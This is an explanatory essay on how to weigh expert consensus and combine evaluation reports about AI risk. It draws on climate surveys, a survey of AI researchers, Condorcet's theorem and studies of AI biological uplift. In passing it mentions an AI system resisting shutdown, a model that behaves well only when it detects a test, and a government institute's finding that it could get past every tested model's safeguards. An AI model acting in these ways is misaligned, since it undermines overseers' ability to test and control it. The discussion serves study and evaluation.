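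Knowledge of the climate was not the only difference between the groups in the 2009 survey. Agreement was lowest among economic geologists, at 47%. They study deposits that are worth extracting, so they may have known less about the climate, or had more reason to dislike the conclusion. Meteorologists had the next lowest figure, 64%, although their subject is much closer to climate science. (Only 36 of them answered.)

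Anderegg, Prall and colleagues (2010), in *Expert Credibility in Climate Change*, inferred researchers' views from public commitments instead of a survey. They listed 1,372 researchers who had signed statements about climate change or helped write the physical science volume of the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They classed people who had signed sceptical statements as unconvinced that humans had caused most of the recent warming, and the others as convinced. They kept only researchers with at least 20 climate-related publications, and ranked them by how much they had published.

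About 66% of the full list were convinced. Scientific American's *Experto Crede* reports that 908 researchers met the 20-paper threshold and that 93 of them were unconvinced, so the convinced share of this group was about 90%. Among the 200 most prolific researchers, it was 97.5%. Most of the increase from 66% came from the threshold, which removed about 80% of the unconvinced researchers but only about 10% of the convinced.

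### Can publication filters exclude dissenters?

A threshold like this would also raise agreement if journals refused to publish dissenters. Suppose 800 researchers accept a claim and 200 equally competent researchers reject it. Half of those who accept it reach 20 papers, but because of hostile reviewers, only a tenth of those who reject it do. The threshold then leaves 400 who accept the claim and 20 who reject it, which raises agreement from 80% to about 95%.

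Some climate sceptics alleged that this had happened. They pointed to stolen emails in which researchers discussed keeping certain papers out of the IPCC's report, although the report did include those papers. Stephen Schneider, who co-wrote the study and edited a climate journal, replied that the sceptics had no data on how often journals rejected their work. His complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that journals treated both sides equally.

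Anderegg and colleagues have a better reply, based on credentials that journals do not control. In a sample of the unconvinced researchers, 30% had no documented PhD or none in the natural sciences, compared with an estimated 5% of scientists publishing in climate journals. Nearly half of the remaining unconvinced researchers specialised in geology. If journals had been suppressing equally qualified people, the two groups should have had similar training, so suppression is unlikely to explain most of the climate result. The same check would be hard to run in AI safety, where few people on either side have a doctorate in the subject.

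Relying on public commitments caused other problems. About 500 of the IPCC authors had signed nothing, and Anderegg and colleagues assumed that these authors were convinced because they had helped write the report. The results were similar when the researchers used signatures alone. They also acknowledged that some employers forbid their staff to sign public statements, so a list of signatories leaves out people who may have firm views.

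### When specialists agree no more than their colleagues

Cook and colleagues collected several surveys that allow the same comparison. The questions differ, so the figures are only comparable within a row.

| Group and year | Whole sample | Those most active in climate research |
|---|---|---|
| Members of two US societies for meteorology and geophysics, 1991 | 66% | 67% |
| Earth scientists, 2009 | 82% | 97% |
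| Climate scientists and public critics of climate science, 2012 | 84% | 89% |
| Scientists at large US universities, 2014 | 92% | 97% |

In 1991, researchers working on global warming were hardly more likely than other members of their societies to say that human-caused warming was already happening, plausibly because the evidence was still thin and specialists knew little that would have changed their colleagues' minds. If so, agreement should rise with expertise only once specialists have seen good evidence that others haven't absorbed. Many questions about future AI are probably closer to the climate question in 1991 than in 2009.

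Cook and colleagues also warn against selecting experts by their opinions. They criticise an estimate of 7% agreement that came from a subgroup chosen because its members were unconvinced. The equivalent mistake in AI would be to survey only people who signed a statement about extinction risk.

### Familiarity and concern among AI researchers

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked for a link between expertise and opinion in AI. Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at the NeurIPS conference, and received 111 responses. To qualify, people needed either a year of postgraduate experience in a machine learning role or one accepted paper. About 66% of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of them from a single AI safety fellowship in Cambridge.

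Respondents rated how well they knew four AI safety concepts and four machine learning concepts, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". They also rated their agreement with nine statements, including that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. Then they read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and rated the statements again.

Many respondents knew little about AI safety. For example, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Those who knew the concept better were less likely to consider the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05).

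Answers also differed by familiarity with scalable oversight, which means ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew at least a fair amount about it, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. But less than a quarter of respondents knew the concept that well, so the 15% represents only three or four people.

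Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with the research. On this reading, researchers who learn why an AI system might resist being turned off find the argument persuasive and become more worried. The causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it and learn the vocabulary than people who find the worry silly.

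The survey can't separate these explanations, but the second probably accounts for a good part of the correlation. Safety researchers rated the statement that risks are overstated 1.57 out of 5 on average, against 3.27 for academics. All nine of the safety researchers' averages are multiples of one seventh, to within rounding, so the group probably had only seven people. Even a group this small can have a large effect. If it makes up a share *p* of the sample, and differs from everyone else by *a* standard deviations on one measure and *b* on the other, it contributes *p*(1 − *p*)*ab* to the size of the correlation between them. Here *p* is about 0.08 and the gap in concern is about 1.4 standard deviations. If the gap in familiarity is 1.5, which is a guess, the contribution is 0.08 × 0.92 × 1.4 × 1.5 ≈ 0.15. About two thirds of the correlation could then come from the difference between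 safety researchers, who chose their jobs, and everyone else.

The random texts were a better test of whether arguments change minds. Three warned about the dangers of advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that mentioned neither artificial general intelligence nor extinction. Field found no significant difference in their effects. But each text took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people (about 22 per text) got past this stage, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect. A stronger test would be to offer a full AI safety course to a random half of a group of researchers who had not asked for one, and compare the two halves a year later.

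The sample is also a weak basis for claims about AI researchers in general. Only about 10% of those emailed responded, and Field acknowledges that people interested in safety may have been more likely to respond. The apparent level of concern also depended on the statement used to measure it. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both.

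### One field, three percentages

Suppose a field has 1,000 AI researchers, of whom 100 specialise in safety. If 80% of the specialists and 30% of the other 900 support a claim, it has 80 + 270 = 350 supporters, or 35% of the field.

One newspaper could report that 80% of experts agree and another that 35% do, and both would be accurate because they count different people as experts. The 80% is the share of people working on safety full time who agree. Among their colleagues the share is 30%, which shows how far the specialists' view has spread. The 35% covers both groups and would be the best guide to how the whole profession would vote. It is a poor guide to the specialists' views, because even if all 100 of them supported the claim, the total would only rise to 37%.

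A survey might not produce any of these figures. If 30% of the specialists reply but only 10% of the others, the sample will contain 30 specialists, of whom 24 support the claim, and 90 others, of whom 27 do. Agreement in the sample is then 51 out of 120, or 42.5%. Someone who knows the true size of each group can correct this by weighting the answers (0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 30% = 35%), but to know those sizes they must first decide who counts as a specialist.

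The weight the 80% deserves depends on why the specialists differ from their colleagues. Many specialists have probably tried to remove the safeguards of an open-weight model, so their view on whether a skilled attacker can do it should count for much more. If the claim is that AI is likely to cause human extinction, self-selection probably explains part of the gap.

### Matching experts to questions

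The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans (2002), in *The third wave of science studies*, distinguish between contributory and interactional expertise, which is useful when considering which experts to ask. A review of their later book in American Scientist (2008) describes contributory expertise as having enough skill and tacit knowledge to participate fully in an activity, such as performing experiments in a specialised science. People with interactional expertise can discuss the work with those who do it, but can't do it themselves.

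*Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), an outline of their full scheme, notes that people who learn a subject only from its papers may not know which papers matter to the field. It describes popular understanding as suitable only for settled science, and most of AI safety is not settled.

Neither kind of expertise requires formal credentials. Collins and Evans discuss Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, where fallout from the Chernobyl disaster had reached the hills. The farmers knew things about local grazing that the government's scientists had overlooked. In AI, someone who breaks models' safeguards as a hobby may have contributory expertise on safeguards without a degree or any publications.

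Who counts as an expert on AI depends on the question. Machine learning researchers are the right people to ask whether a training method makes a model more honest. But they are mostly guessing about whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work, and a virologist with laboratory experience is a much better judge. Security specialists are used to opponents who adapt, so they should have a large say on whether safeguards will survive a determined attack. The effect of AI on wages is mainly a question for labour economists, although they need machine learning researchers to tell them what the models can do.

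Many important questions span several subjects. Whether AI makes a biological attack more likely depends on what a model can explain, whether a novice could carry out the steps, and how many people would want to try. A survey that asks all three kinds of specialist for an overall answer mostly collects opinions on subjects outside their own. It would be better to ask each group about the part it knows and then combine the answers. The people who combine them need interactional expertise in all three subjects, which is rare and hard to identify from a publication list.

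Field's results suggest that AI expertise is already divided in this way. The safety researchers knew more about safety concepts than the other respondents, but slightly less about machine learning.

### Systems that do not exist yet

Nobody has contributory expertise on an AI system that nobody has built, but some people's opinions about such systems may still be better than others'. Before the first nuclear reactor was built, physicists could predict a fair amount about how it would behave, because they had measured how neutrons interact with uranium and had a theory that connected those measurements to a working reactor. AI researchers have plenty of measurements of current models, but no comparable theory for predicting the behavior of much more capable ones.

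Expertise on current models is most useful for predicting the next few months, and becomes less useful for predictions further ahead. Forecasters can help, because they may have a record that others can check. But a good record on questions that resolve within a year is only modest evidence of skill at predicting something decades away, or a catastrophe that could happen only once. Philosophers and theorists can judge whether an argument about advanced AI is valid, but a valid argument may still rest on premises that won't be true of the systems companies build.

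Field notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, puts it at effectively zero. Most researchers are presumably between these extremes, but accomplished people would be unlikely to differ this much if they had a reliable method for answering the question. A survey on a question like this measures informed opinion, and even close agreement would be much weaker evidence than agreement about something the respondents had tested.

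Governments may have to act on such opinions anyway, because, as Collins and Evans point out, political decisions move faster than scientific consensus forms.

### Company employees

Employees of AI companies are often the only people who have worked with an unreleased model, so they can know things that no outside expert does. They may also own shares in the company, hope for promotion, or have signed agreements that limit what they can say.

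Outsiders can have conflicts of interest too. An academic whose grants come from a foundation worried about AI has a reason to find risks, and so does a non-profit that raises money to reduce them. Field's survey received funding from the fellowship that supplied most of its safety researchers. A reader would want to know about a similar link if a company had paid for the survey, though the link doesn't make the results wrong.

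People don't always answer in line with their employer's apparent interest. Field's industry respondents were somewhat more inclined than academics to consider catastrophic risks overstated (an average of 3.57 against 3.27), but less inclined to say that safety work slows progress and wastes time (1.86 against 2.29). However, there were fewer than 20 industry respondents, and the category covered anyone working on AI in industry.

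Disclosure is the usual remedy for conflicts of interest, and the United Nations requires members of its AI panel to declare financial, professional and personal interests. But readers may make little use of this information. In an experiment described in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, people believed a scientific claim slightly less when the person disputing it had relevant expertise, but whether that person had a conflict of interest made no significant difference.

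Researchers who report agreement should give the figures both with and without company employees. If agreement is 70% with them and 68% without, their conflicts of interest can't have affected the total much. If it falls from 70% to 50%, readers need to know, although they can't tell from the gap alone whether the employees were biased or better informed. More specific questions can help them judge. An employee's claim that her company's safeguards are adequate is hard to separate from loyalty, but outside testers may later be able to check her statement that a model got past a particular filter. Anonymous surveys also help, because an employee who can't sign a public statement may still be willing to answer one.

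## When agreement among sources is evidence

Suppose a researcher has decided who counts as an expert and finds that 90% of the experts accept a claim. Their agreement is evidence for the claim only if they would have been less likely to agree had it been false. Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, uses the philosopher Alvin Goldman's example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he tells them. A thousand followers would agree with him whether he was right or wrong, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own statement.

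### Condorcet's result

The classic argument for trusting a majority comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published it in 1785. Suppose 11 judges vote on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The probability that at least six of them are right is

P = Σ C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11−k) ≈ 0.75

The sum runs from k = 6 to k = 11, and C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of 11. The majority is right about 75% of the time, although no single judge is right more than 60% of the time. With 101 such judges the figure rises to about 98%, and it approaches 100% as the number of judges grows.

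The result assumes that the question has two possible answers, that the judges vote for what they believe, that each judge is more likely to be right than wrong, and that their errors are independent. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 25% of the time, and adding judges lowers that chance further. Miller notes that it is unclear which real cases meet these conditions, or how anyone could tell. Security testers have a record that others can check, but there is no good way to show that experts do better than a coin toss on questions about AI systems that nobody has built yet.

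### The cost of dependence

Suppose ten testers each estimate how often an attack gets past a model's safeguards. Each estimate has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two testers have correlation ρ. The average of n such estimates has variance (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ), compared with σ²/n if the errors were independent. So the n estimates are worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones, called the effective number of sources:

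n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ten reports and ρ = 0.5, the effective number of reports is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. More reports of the same kind add little, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 2. With ρ = 0.1, the effective number for ten reports is about 5.3. Someone who already has ten similar reports will usually learn more from one that uses a different method than from ten more like them.

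The correlation that matters, ρ, is between the sources' errors rather than their conclusions, because ten accurate reports will agree closely simply by being accurate. Nobody can observe the errors without already knowing the answer, so readers usually have to guess ρ from what the sources share, such as data, authors, funding or, for AI models, benchmarks.

Likelihood ratios show the same problem for yes-or-no claims. If a source has a 75% chance of affirming a claim when it is true and a 25% chance when it is false, its affirmation multiplies the odds of the claim by 3. Ten independent affirmations multiply the odds by 3^10, or 59,049. A reader who began with a probability of 1% (odds of 1 to 99) would move to above 99.8%. If nine of the sources had copied the tenth, the ten affirmations would count as one, and the reader should move only from 1% to about 3%.

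Readers often don't know whether sources copied one another, and even a small chance that they did can greatly weaken the evidence from their agreement. Suppose each of ten sources has a 0.75 probability of affirming a claim if it is true and 0.25 if it is false, and there is a 1% chance that nine of them copied the tenth. The probability that all ten affirm the claim is then 0.01 × 0.75 + 0.99 × 0.75^10 ≈ 0.063 if it is true, and 0.01 × 0.25 + 0.99 × 0.25^10 ≈ 0.0025 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is about 25, compared with 59,049 if the sources were certain to be independent.

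Miller objects to Goldman's emphasis on independence because people who divide up the work and criticise each other's reasoning often reach better conclusions than people working alone. If discussion raised the accuracy of each of Condorcet's 11 judges from 60% to 80% but made them all vote the same way, the group would be right 80% of the time instead of 75%. The evidence that discussion improves accuracy is mixed. Miller's survey of the literature cites some studies in which groups converged on the truth and others in which discussion made them more extreme. A sensible compromise is for experts to record their judgements before and after discussion, so that readers can see both.

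### Estimating competence from matching answers

Condorcet's argument needs a figure for how competent the judges are, which cultural consensus theory estimates from their answers alone. The anthropologists Kimball Romney and Susan Weller and the psychologist William Batchelder set out the theory in 1986 to work out what a community believes when the researcher has no answer key.

Each respondent answers the same series of questions on one topic, without consulting the others. The model assumes that there is a single set of shared answers and that the questions are equally difficult. Respondent i knows the answer to a given question with probability D_i, called competence, and otherwise guesses at random among L options. Two respondents match if both know the answer, and otherwise they match by luck with probability 1/L. Their expected rate of matching is therefore

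M_ij = D_i D_j + (1 − D_i D_j) / L

The researcher can observe M_ij, correct it for guessing, and obtain the product of the two competences:

D_i D_j = (L × M_ij − 1) / (L − 1)

Three respondents are enough to solve for each person's competence. Suppose they answer many true-or-false questions, so L = 2. Ann and Ben match on 77% of them, Ann and Carl on 72.5%, and Ben and Carl on 65%. Correcting these rates for guessing gives 0.54, 0.45 and 0.30, which are the products of each pair's competences. Ann's competence is √(0.54 × 0.45 / 0.30) = 0.9, and the same calculation gives 0.6 for Ben and 0.5 for Carl.

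The researcher then weights the answers by competence. Ann gives the shared answer 95% of the time, including correct guesses on half of the questions she doesn't know, so her answer has a likelihood ratio of 19 to 1. The ratios for Ben and Carl are 4 to 1 and 3 to 1. If Ann says "true" and the other two say "false", the odds favour "true" by 19 to 12, although a simple majority would have chosen "false".

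The method fails badly when respondents share errors. Suppose Ann works alone and has a true competence of 0.8, while Ben and Carl copy their answers from a website with a competence of 0.4. Ben and Carl match on every question, and each matches Ann on 66% of them. The corrected products are 1 for Ben and Carl and 0.32 for each pair that includes Ann. The formula gives Ben and Carl a competence of 1 and Ann a competence of 0.32, so the researcher would trust Ben and Carl completely and mostly ignore Ann, even though she is the most competent.

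Researchers usually check that one pattern of answers dominates the data. If all the respondents had used the same website, their answers would still pass this check, and the model would rate them all as perfectly competent.

This may not matter to an anthropologist. If she concludes that everyone in a village believes a certain plant cures fever, she can be right about the belief whether or not the plant works. The theory can also help estimate what AI experts believe, but it can't show that their beliefs are true. Agreement among several language models classifying abstracts doesn't show that their classifications are accurate either, because the models probably learned from much of the same text.

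### Miller's conditions

Miller asks when someone who can't judge a claim directly may infer it from a consensus. His argument runs as follows:

1. A consensus is probably based on knowledge if knowledge is the best explanation of why it exists.
2. The rival explanations are luck, shared error, and agreement for reasons unrelated to the truth.
3. These rivals become poor explanations when the experts share standards, rely on varied evidence and are socially diverse.
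4. A consensus that meets all three conditions is therefore probably based on knowledge.

Someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock is right by luck. Experts make the same error when the available evidence misleads them all, or when they share a prejudice that they are unlikely to notice. They may also agree for reasons unrelated to whether the claim is true, such as wanting to protect their funding. Miller treats his conditions as matters of degree. If a consensus fails them, the claim may still be true, but the agreement gives no extra reason to believe it.

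For their agreement to count as evidence, experts need shared standards, including a shared understanding of the claim they agree on. Miller cites the document from the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, which by one account won wide support partly by leaving terms such as "reproductive rights" open to interpretation. He doesn't require experts to agree on everything. Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about reality, but they use the same mathematics, so their consensus extends only to its predictions. In AI, "aligned" is a risky word because some members of a panel might take it to mean that a model refuses harmful requests, and others that it has no hidden goals.

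**Varied evidence.** If a pattern shows up under several kinds of microscope, a defect in one of them is unlikely to have produced it. Velasco and colleagues point out that evolution has this kind of support from genetics, fossils, anatomy and molecular biology. Miller requires only that the evidence *appear* to converge and that the experts have not ignored or suppressed contrary evidence. He thinks a stricter test would be unworkable because scientists can weigh different kinds of evidence in several ways and get different results.

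**Social diversity.** Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, supported by population studies and chemical studies of smoke. Tobacco companies then turn out to have funded all the studies. The evidence is as varied as before, but the companies' influence now explains the agreement better than knowledge does. Miller would therefore want the consensus to include non-smokers and researchers without ties to the industry. He also wants other kinds of diversity, such as gender, to guard against biases that nobody has thought of.

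### Is a large, mixed group enough?

Aviezer Tucker, in *The epistemic significance of consensus* (2003), treats shared knowledge as one of several possible explanations for a consensus. By Miller's account, he thinks it is the best explanation when a large group agrees without coercion and its members share no interest or bias that would explain their agreement. The philosopher Miriam Solomon objects that people with different biases can still reach the same conclusion.

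For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, for example, the accepted view was that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. A prominent scientist had published a study that appeared to refute the rival theory that bacteria caused them. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive. Drug companies earned more from antacids that patients took continually than they would have from a single course of antibiotics. Respect for authority, a plausible theory and commercial interest all favoured the same mistake. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria to challenge the consensus, and he and Robin Warren later won a Nobel Prize for their work.

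Tucker replies that many separate biases are very unlikely to produce agreement. Miller answers that this holds only for complete agreement. If each of 100 people has a 95% chance of accepting a claim, all of them will accept it only 0.6% of the time, but at least 90 will accept it about 99% of the time. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that nearly everyone already leans strongly the same way, which Tucker doubts. The ulcer case shows that such a shared leaning can occur, but how often it does is an empirical question. Miller leaves open whether consensus based on knowledge is common or rare.

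Social diversity is the most disputed of Miller's conditions. One objection is that scientists discovered a great deal while excluding most women and most of the world. Miller replies that diversity comes in degrees, and that the exclusion did harm, for example by producing theories of human evolution that gave women a passive role. Jacob Stegenga, another philosopher, argues that rigorous methods for assessing evidence can limit individual bias, and that too much diversity makes this harder. He may be right about how experts should work, but outsiders can rarely tell whether experts applied such methods well. They can more easily find out who paid the experts.

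A consensus about AI risk would satisfy this condition better if it included people who entered the field for unrelated reasons, and company employees as well as academics who don't depend on companies for money.

### When dissent strengthens the case

If nine of the ten sources in the earlier example affirm the claim and one denies it, the evidence can be much stronger than if all ten affirm it. When all ten affirm it, the combined likelihood ratio is only about 25, because there is a 1% chance that nine of the sources copied the tenth. A denial rules out that possibility. The denial has a likelihood ratio of 1 to 3, so if the sources are independent, the combined ratio is 3^9 / 3 = 6,561.

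Dellsén, in *Consensus versus Unanimity*, develops this idea for experts. He compares a consensus with some dissent to unanimity, from the viewpoint of a layperson who knows only how many experts accept a theory. Unanimity may be a sign of groupthink, which he defines as a situation in which, once a majority has formed, virtually everyone else adopts its view uncritically. In the early 1900s, for example, several French physicists reported seeing "N-rays", a nonexistent form of radiation that the eminent physicist René Blondlot claimed to have discovered.

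Dellsén gives an example with 100 experts, in which a layperson already knows that at least 51 accept a theory and puts the chance of groupthink at 1%. Without groupthink, each of the other 49 has a 90% chance of accepting the theory if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. Support for the theory then peaks when 95 experts accept it, and acceptance by all 100 supports it only about as much as acceptance by 86. This is partly because 49 independent experts would all accept a true theory only 0.6% of the time (0.9^49), so even a slight chance of groupthink becomes a serious rival explanation for unanimity.

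Dellsén also derives a general condition. Let C be a consensus with some dissent, U unanimity, T the truth of the theory and G groupthink. C then supports the theory more than U does if and only if

P(C | T, not G) / P(U | T, not G) > P(C | G) / P(U | G)

In other words, dissent must be more likely among experts who think for themselves about a true theory than among experts who follow the majority. This condition would fail if an outside company paid a few experts to dissent, because they would do so whatever the others were thinking. Dellsén also excludes facts that nobody could reasonably expect experts to get wrong, such as the rough shape of the Earth.

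He considers the objection that laypeople usually know something about the theory besides what experts think of it. He replies that the experts usually have the same information and are better at judging it. He also concedes that some of his assumptions are unrealistic, but thinks they still show which factors matter.

The condition above assumes there is zero chance that independent-minded experts would nearly all accept a false theory, and this assumption limits the argument in AI. Dellsén thinks it is close enough to the truth, since such agreement would normally be due to groupthink. But if a model behaves well only when it detects a test, nearly all of a hundred careful researchers could misjudge it without any groupthink. A dissenter among them would be evidence that people were free to disagree, but not that the tests were sound.

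Disagreement on related questions can also be some evidence that a consensus is justified. Dellsén, in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus*, argues that experts who agree on an unjustified theory probably agree too easily, and so would tend to agree on other questions in their field. For example, if 80% of groups with a justified consensus disagreed about related questions, and 40% of groups with an unjustified one did, finding such disagreement would double the odds that the consensus was justified. AI researchers disagree about a great deal, so their agreement on a specific claim, such as that a skilled attacker can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, deserves somewhat more weight.

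### Agreement that masks disagreement

Experts sometimes hide useful information about their disagreements. The philosopher John Beatty studied a panel of geneticists convened by the US National Academy of Sciences, whose report, *The Biological Effects of Atomic Radiation*, was published in 1956. According to Dellsén, the report gave an agreed position on key issues, such as how much mutation different doses of radiation would probably cause, but did not reveal how far the members disagreed about the uncertainty of these results or how to calculate them. Miller's summary also describes major disagreements about the safe ranges themselves.

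According to Beatty, the geneticists feared that physicists would claim authority over radiation safety if the panel seemed divided. They also believed that the public couldn't cope well with scientific uncertainty. Both concerns gave the members a motive to appear united, whether or not the agreed figures were correct.

The panel could have published the range of its members' estimates along with its figure, which would still have given governments a number they could use. A full account of the dispute might have led governments to ignore the experts altogether, but if Dellsén is right, it would have given readers more reason to trust the points on which the members did agree.

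Beatty has also argued that a consensus may mainly show that researchers trust one another's results, not that each has tested the theory. This is unavoidable in large fields, but it means one bad result can support many people's opinions.

### Questions to ask about a claimed consensus

- What exactly did the experts accept, and what result would change their minds? If they give very different answers, they may be agreeing only on a form of words.
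- How many separate bodies of evidence are there? Ten papers that analyse the same dataset may be worth little more than one, and two panels with many of the same members are not two independent panels.
- Do these experts have a record on similar questions? Without one, there may be no reason to assume that they are right more often than not.
- Did they form their views before or after hearing what the others thought?
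- What would it have cost an expert to disagree, and were the answers anonymous?
- Who dissents, and why? An objection to the method that everyone else used deserves more attention than a general complaint about the majority.
- What did the experts disagree about, and did they publish it? If a panel on a new and difficult subject reports no disagreement at all, ask to see its members' individual estimates.

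## Combining evaluation reports on AI models

Evaluation reports are the main public evidence about what a new AI model can do. People often cite several of them as a sign that experts agree on a claim, such as that current models could help someone make a biological weapon. Agreement is hard to infer from these reports because testers rarely ask exactly the same question, models change every few months, and the company that built a model usually decides who may test it before release.

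### Who writes evaluation reports

AI companies write most evaluation reports on AI models. When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card (also called a model card) describing its safety tests and conclusions. System cards name the model and cover many kinds of risk, and their writers can test versions that outsiders never see. They tend to give less detail about methods. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), a study of how companies report chemical and biological tests, notes that several developers share many details privately with national institutes. It argues that publishing more would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements.

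The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested more than 30 leading AI systems since November 2023, some of them before release. For two years, it shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, and then published its first public summary, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. The report gives scores and trends but doesn't name the models, and it omits details of the most sensitive tests to prevent misuse.

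Non-profits and research organisations also test models, sometimes on commission. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial with 157 participants that AISI paid for. Outside groups usually publish their own studies like academic papers, with the methods and limitations, but when they test a model for its developer, the result may first appear as a sentence in a system card. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Mythos 5, was still well below its engineers at automating AI research. The model had also been tested by METR, a non-profit best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Anthropic wrote that METR's testing was consistent with its own finding, but didn't include METR's evidence in that sentence.

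National institutes sometimes test models together, and a joint test is still one test no matter how many institutes sign the report. The British and American institutes published a joint report on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024. A larger group now cooperates through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In February 2026, AISI published an update on a recent meeting of the network.

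### A procedure for combining them

1. Fix the claim. "AI helps people make biological weapons" is too vague to test. "Access to a model released in 2026 makes a novice more likely to complete this laboratory task than internet access alone" is specific enough.
2. Put the reports in a table, with columns for the model version, the date, the test, the effort that went into getting the model to perform well, whether its safeguards were on, the comparison group, and any threshold that the testers used.
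3. Remove duplicates, so that each test appears once.
4. Grade the quality of each report, preferably before looking at its result.
5. Combine the results, using a method that suits how similar the tests are.
6. List what is missing, including any models, users or outcomes that nobody has tested.

Most of the columns in step 2 record factors that can change the result. One is elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. When AISI spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions it gave to one leading model, the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. A low score after an afternoon's work may therefore reflect the testers' effort more than the model's ability.

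What a test measures also depends on safeguards: with them off, it measures what the model could do for someone who had got past them, and with them on, what an ordinary customer can get. The gap between the two depends on the attacker and changes quickly. AISI found a general way past the safeguards of every system it tested, but the expert time needed rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

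The meaning of a result also depends on the comparison group. A model that outscores experts on a written test may add little to what a novice can already do with the internet. Even when a model helps novices a lot, they may still perform far below experts.

Duplicate reports of the same trial are easy to miss. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models helped 153 novices with laboratory work. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, summarised it in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*. One of the people who worked on the trial also described it in a post published by METR (2026), and many news articles covered it. Researchers at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, later analysed the participants' conversations with the models. Their analysis helps explain the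 trial's results, but it isn't a second trial.

Reviewers can grade an evaluation's quality by checking whether participants were randomly assigned access to the model, whether the people scoring the results knew who had it, whether the testers chose their main outcome beforehand, how many people took part, and who funded it. If reviewers grade the evaluation before seeing its result, an unwelcome finding can't lower the grade.

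### Vote counting, pooling and structured narrative

Vote counting means sorting the reports by whether they found an effect and accepting the majority result. Its main flaw is that it treats studies too small to detect an effect as evidence that there is none. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If AI really did double the odds, a majority of three such trials would detect this about 30% of the time, and a majority of 11 only about 17% of the time. The majority gets less reliable as trials are added, as Condorcet showed for judges who are each more likely to be wrong than right.

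Counting is appropriate when the question is how many organisations hold a position, such as how many developers have added safeguards against biological misuse. It can also be a fallback when reports give only the direction of each effect, as long as each independent study is counted once. Hong and colleagues found that the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they monitored. Their study should still be counted once, because the same people attempted all the steps, and someone who fails an early step can't reach the later ones.

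Inverse-variance pooling uses the size and precision of each result. If study i gives an estimate y_i with standard error s_i, its weight is w_i = 1/s_i², and

pooled estimate = Σ w_i y_i / Σ w_i

standard error of the pooled estimate = 1 / √(Σ w_i)

For a ratio, such as the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, y_i is the natural logarithm of the ratio.

Suppose four similar trials each find a ratio of 1.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9 to 2.4. None is statistically significant, so a vote count records all four as evidence against an effect. Pooling the trials halves the standard error and gives a ratio of 1.5 with an interval from 1.2 to 1.9, which is fairly good evidence that AI helps.

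Pooling the results is legitimate only if the studies measure roughly the same effect. If the true effect varies somewhat between them, a random-effects model accounts for this by adding the between-study variance, τ², to each study's sampling variance, s_i². The studies must also be independent, because shared participants or test questions lower the effective number of sources and make the pooled interval too narrow.

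When studies differ too much to pool, a structured narrative is the best option. The writer groups the results by model, user and outcome, states what each group supports, and explains why the groups differ. This leaves the writer so much freedom that they can easily build the narrative around a favourite study. Two good safeguards are to choose the groups before reading the results and to have a second person write the summary independently.

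### Do current models help people make biological weapons?

In July 2025, OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent "High" for biological and chemical capability as a precaution, but said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Over the next 14 months, the answers in other reports to whether a model could give such help appeared to range from a clear yes to a no.

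| Report | Model | Who used it | Test or judgement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Company's own assessment | Could it meaningfully help a novice? | Treated as "High" as a precaution |
| AISI, December 2025 | Not named | Non-experts | Writing a feasible laboratory protocol | 4.7 times the odds of success with AI |
| Hong and colleagues, February 2026 | Mid-2025 models from three developers | 153 novices in a laboratory | Completing three core tasks | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |
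| Zhang and colleagues, February 2026 | Mostly mid-2025 models | 57 novices at computers | Accuracy on biology problems | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Company's own assessment | Two thresholds for weapons | First reached, second not |

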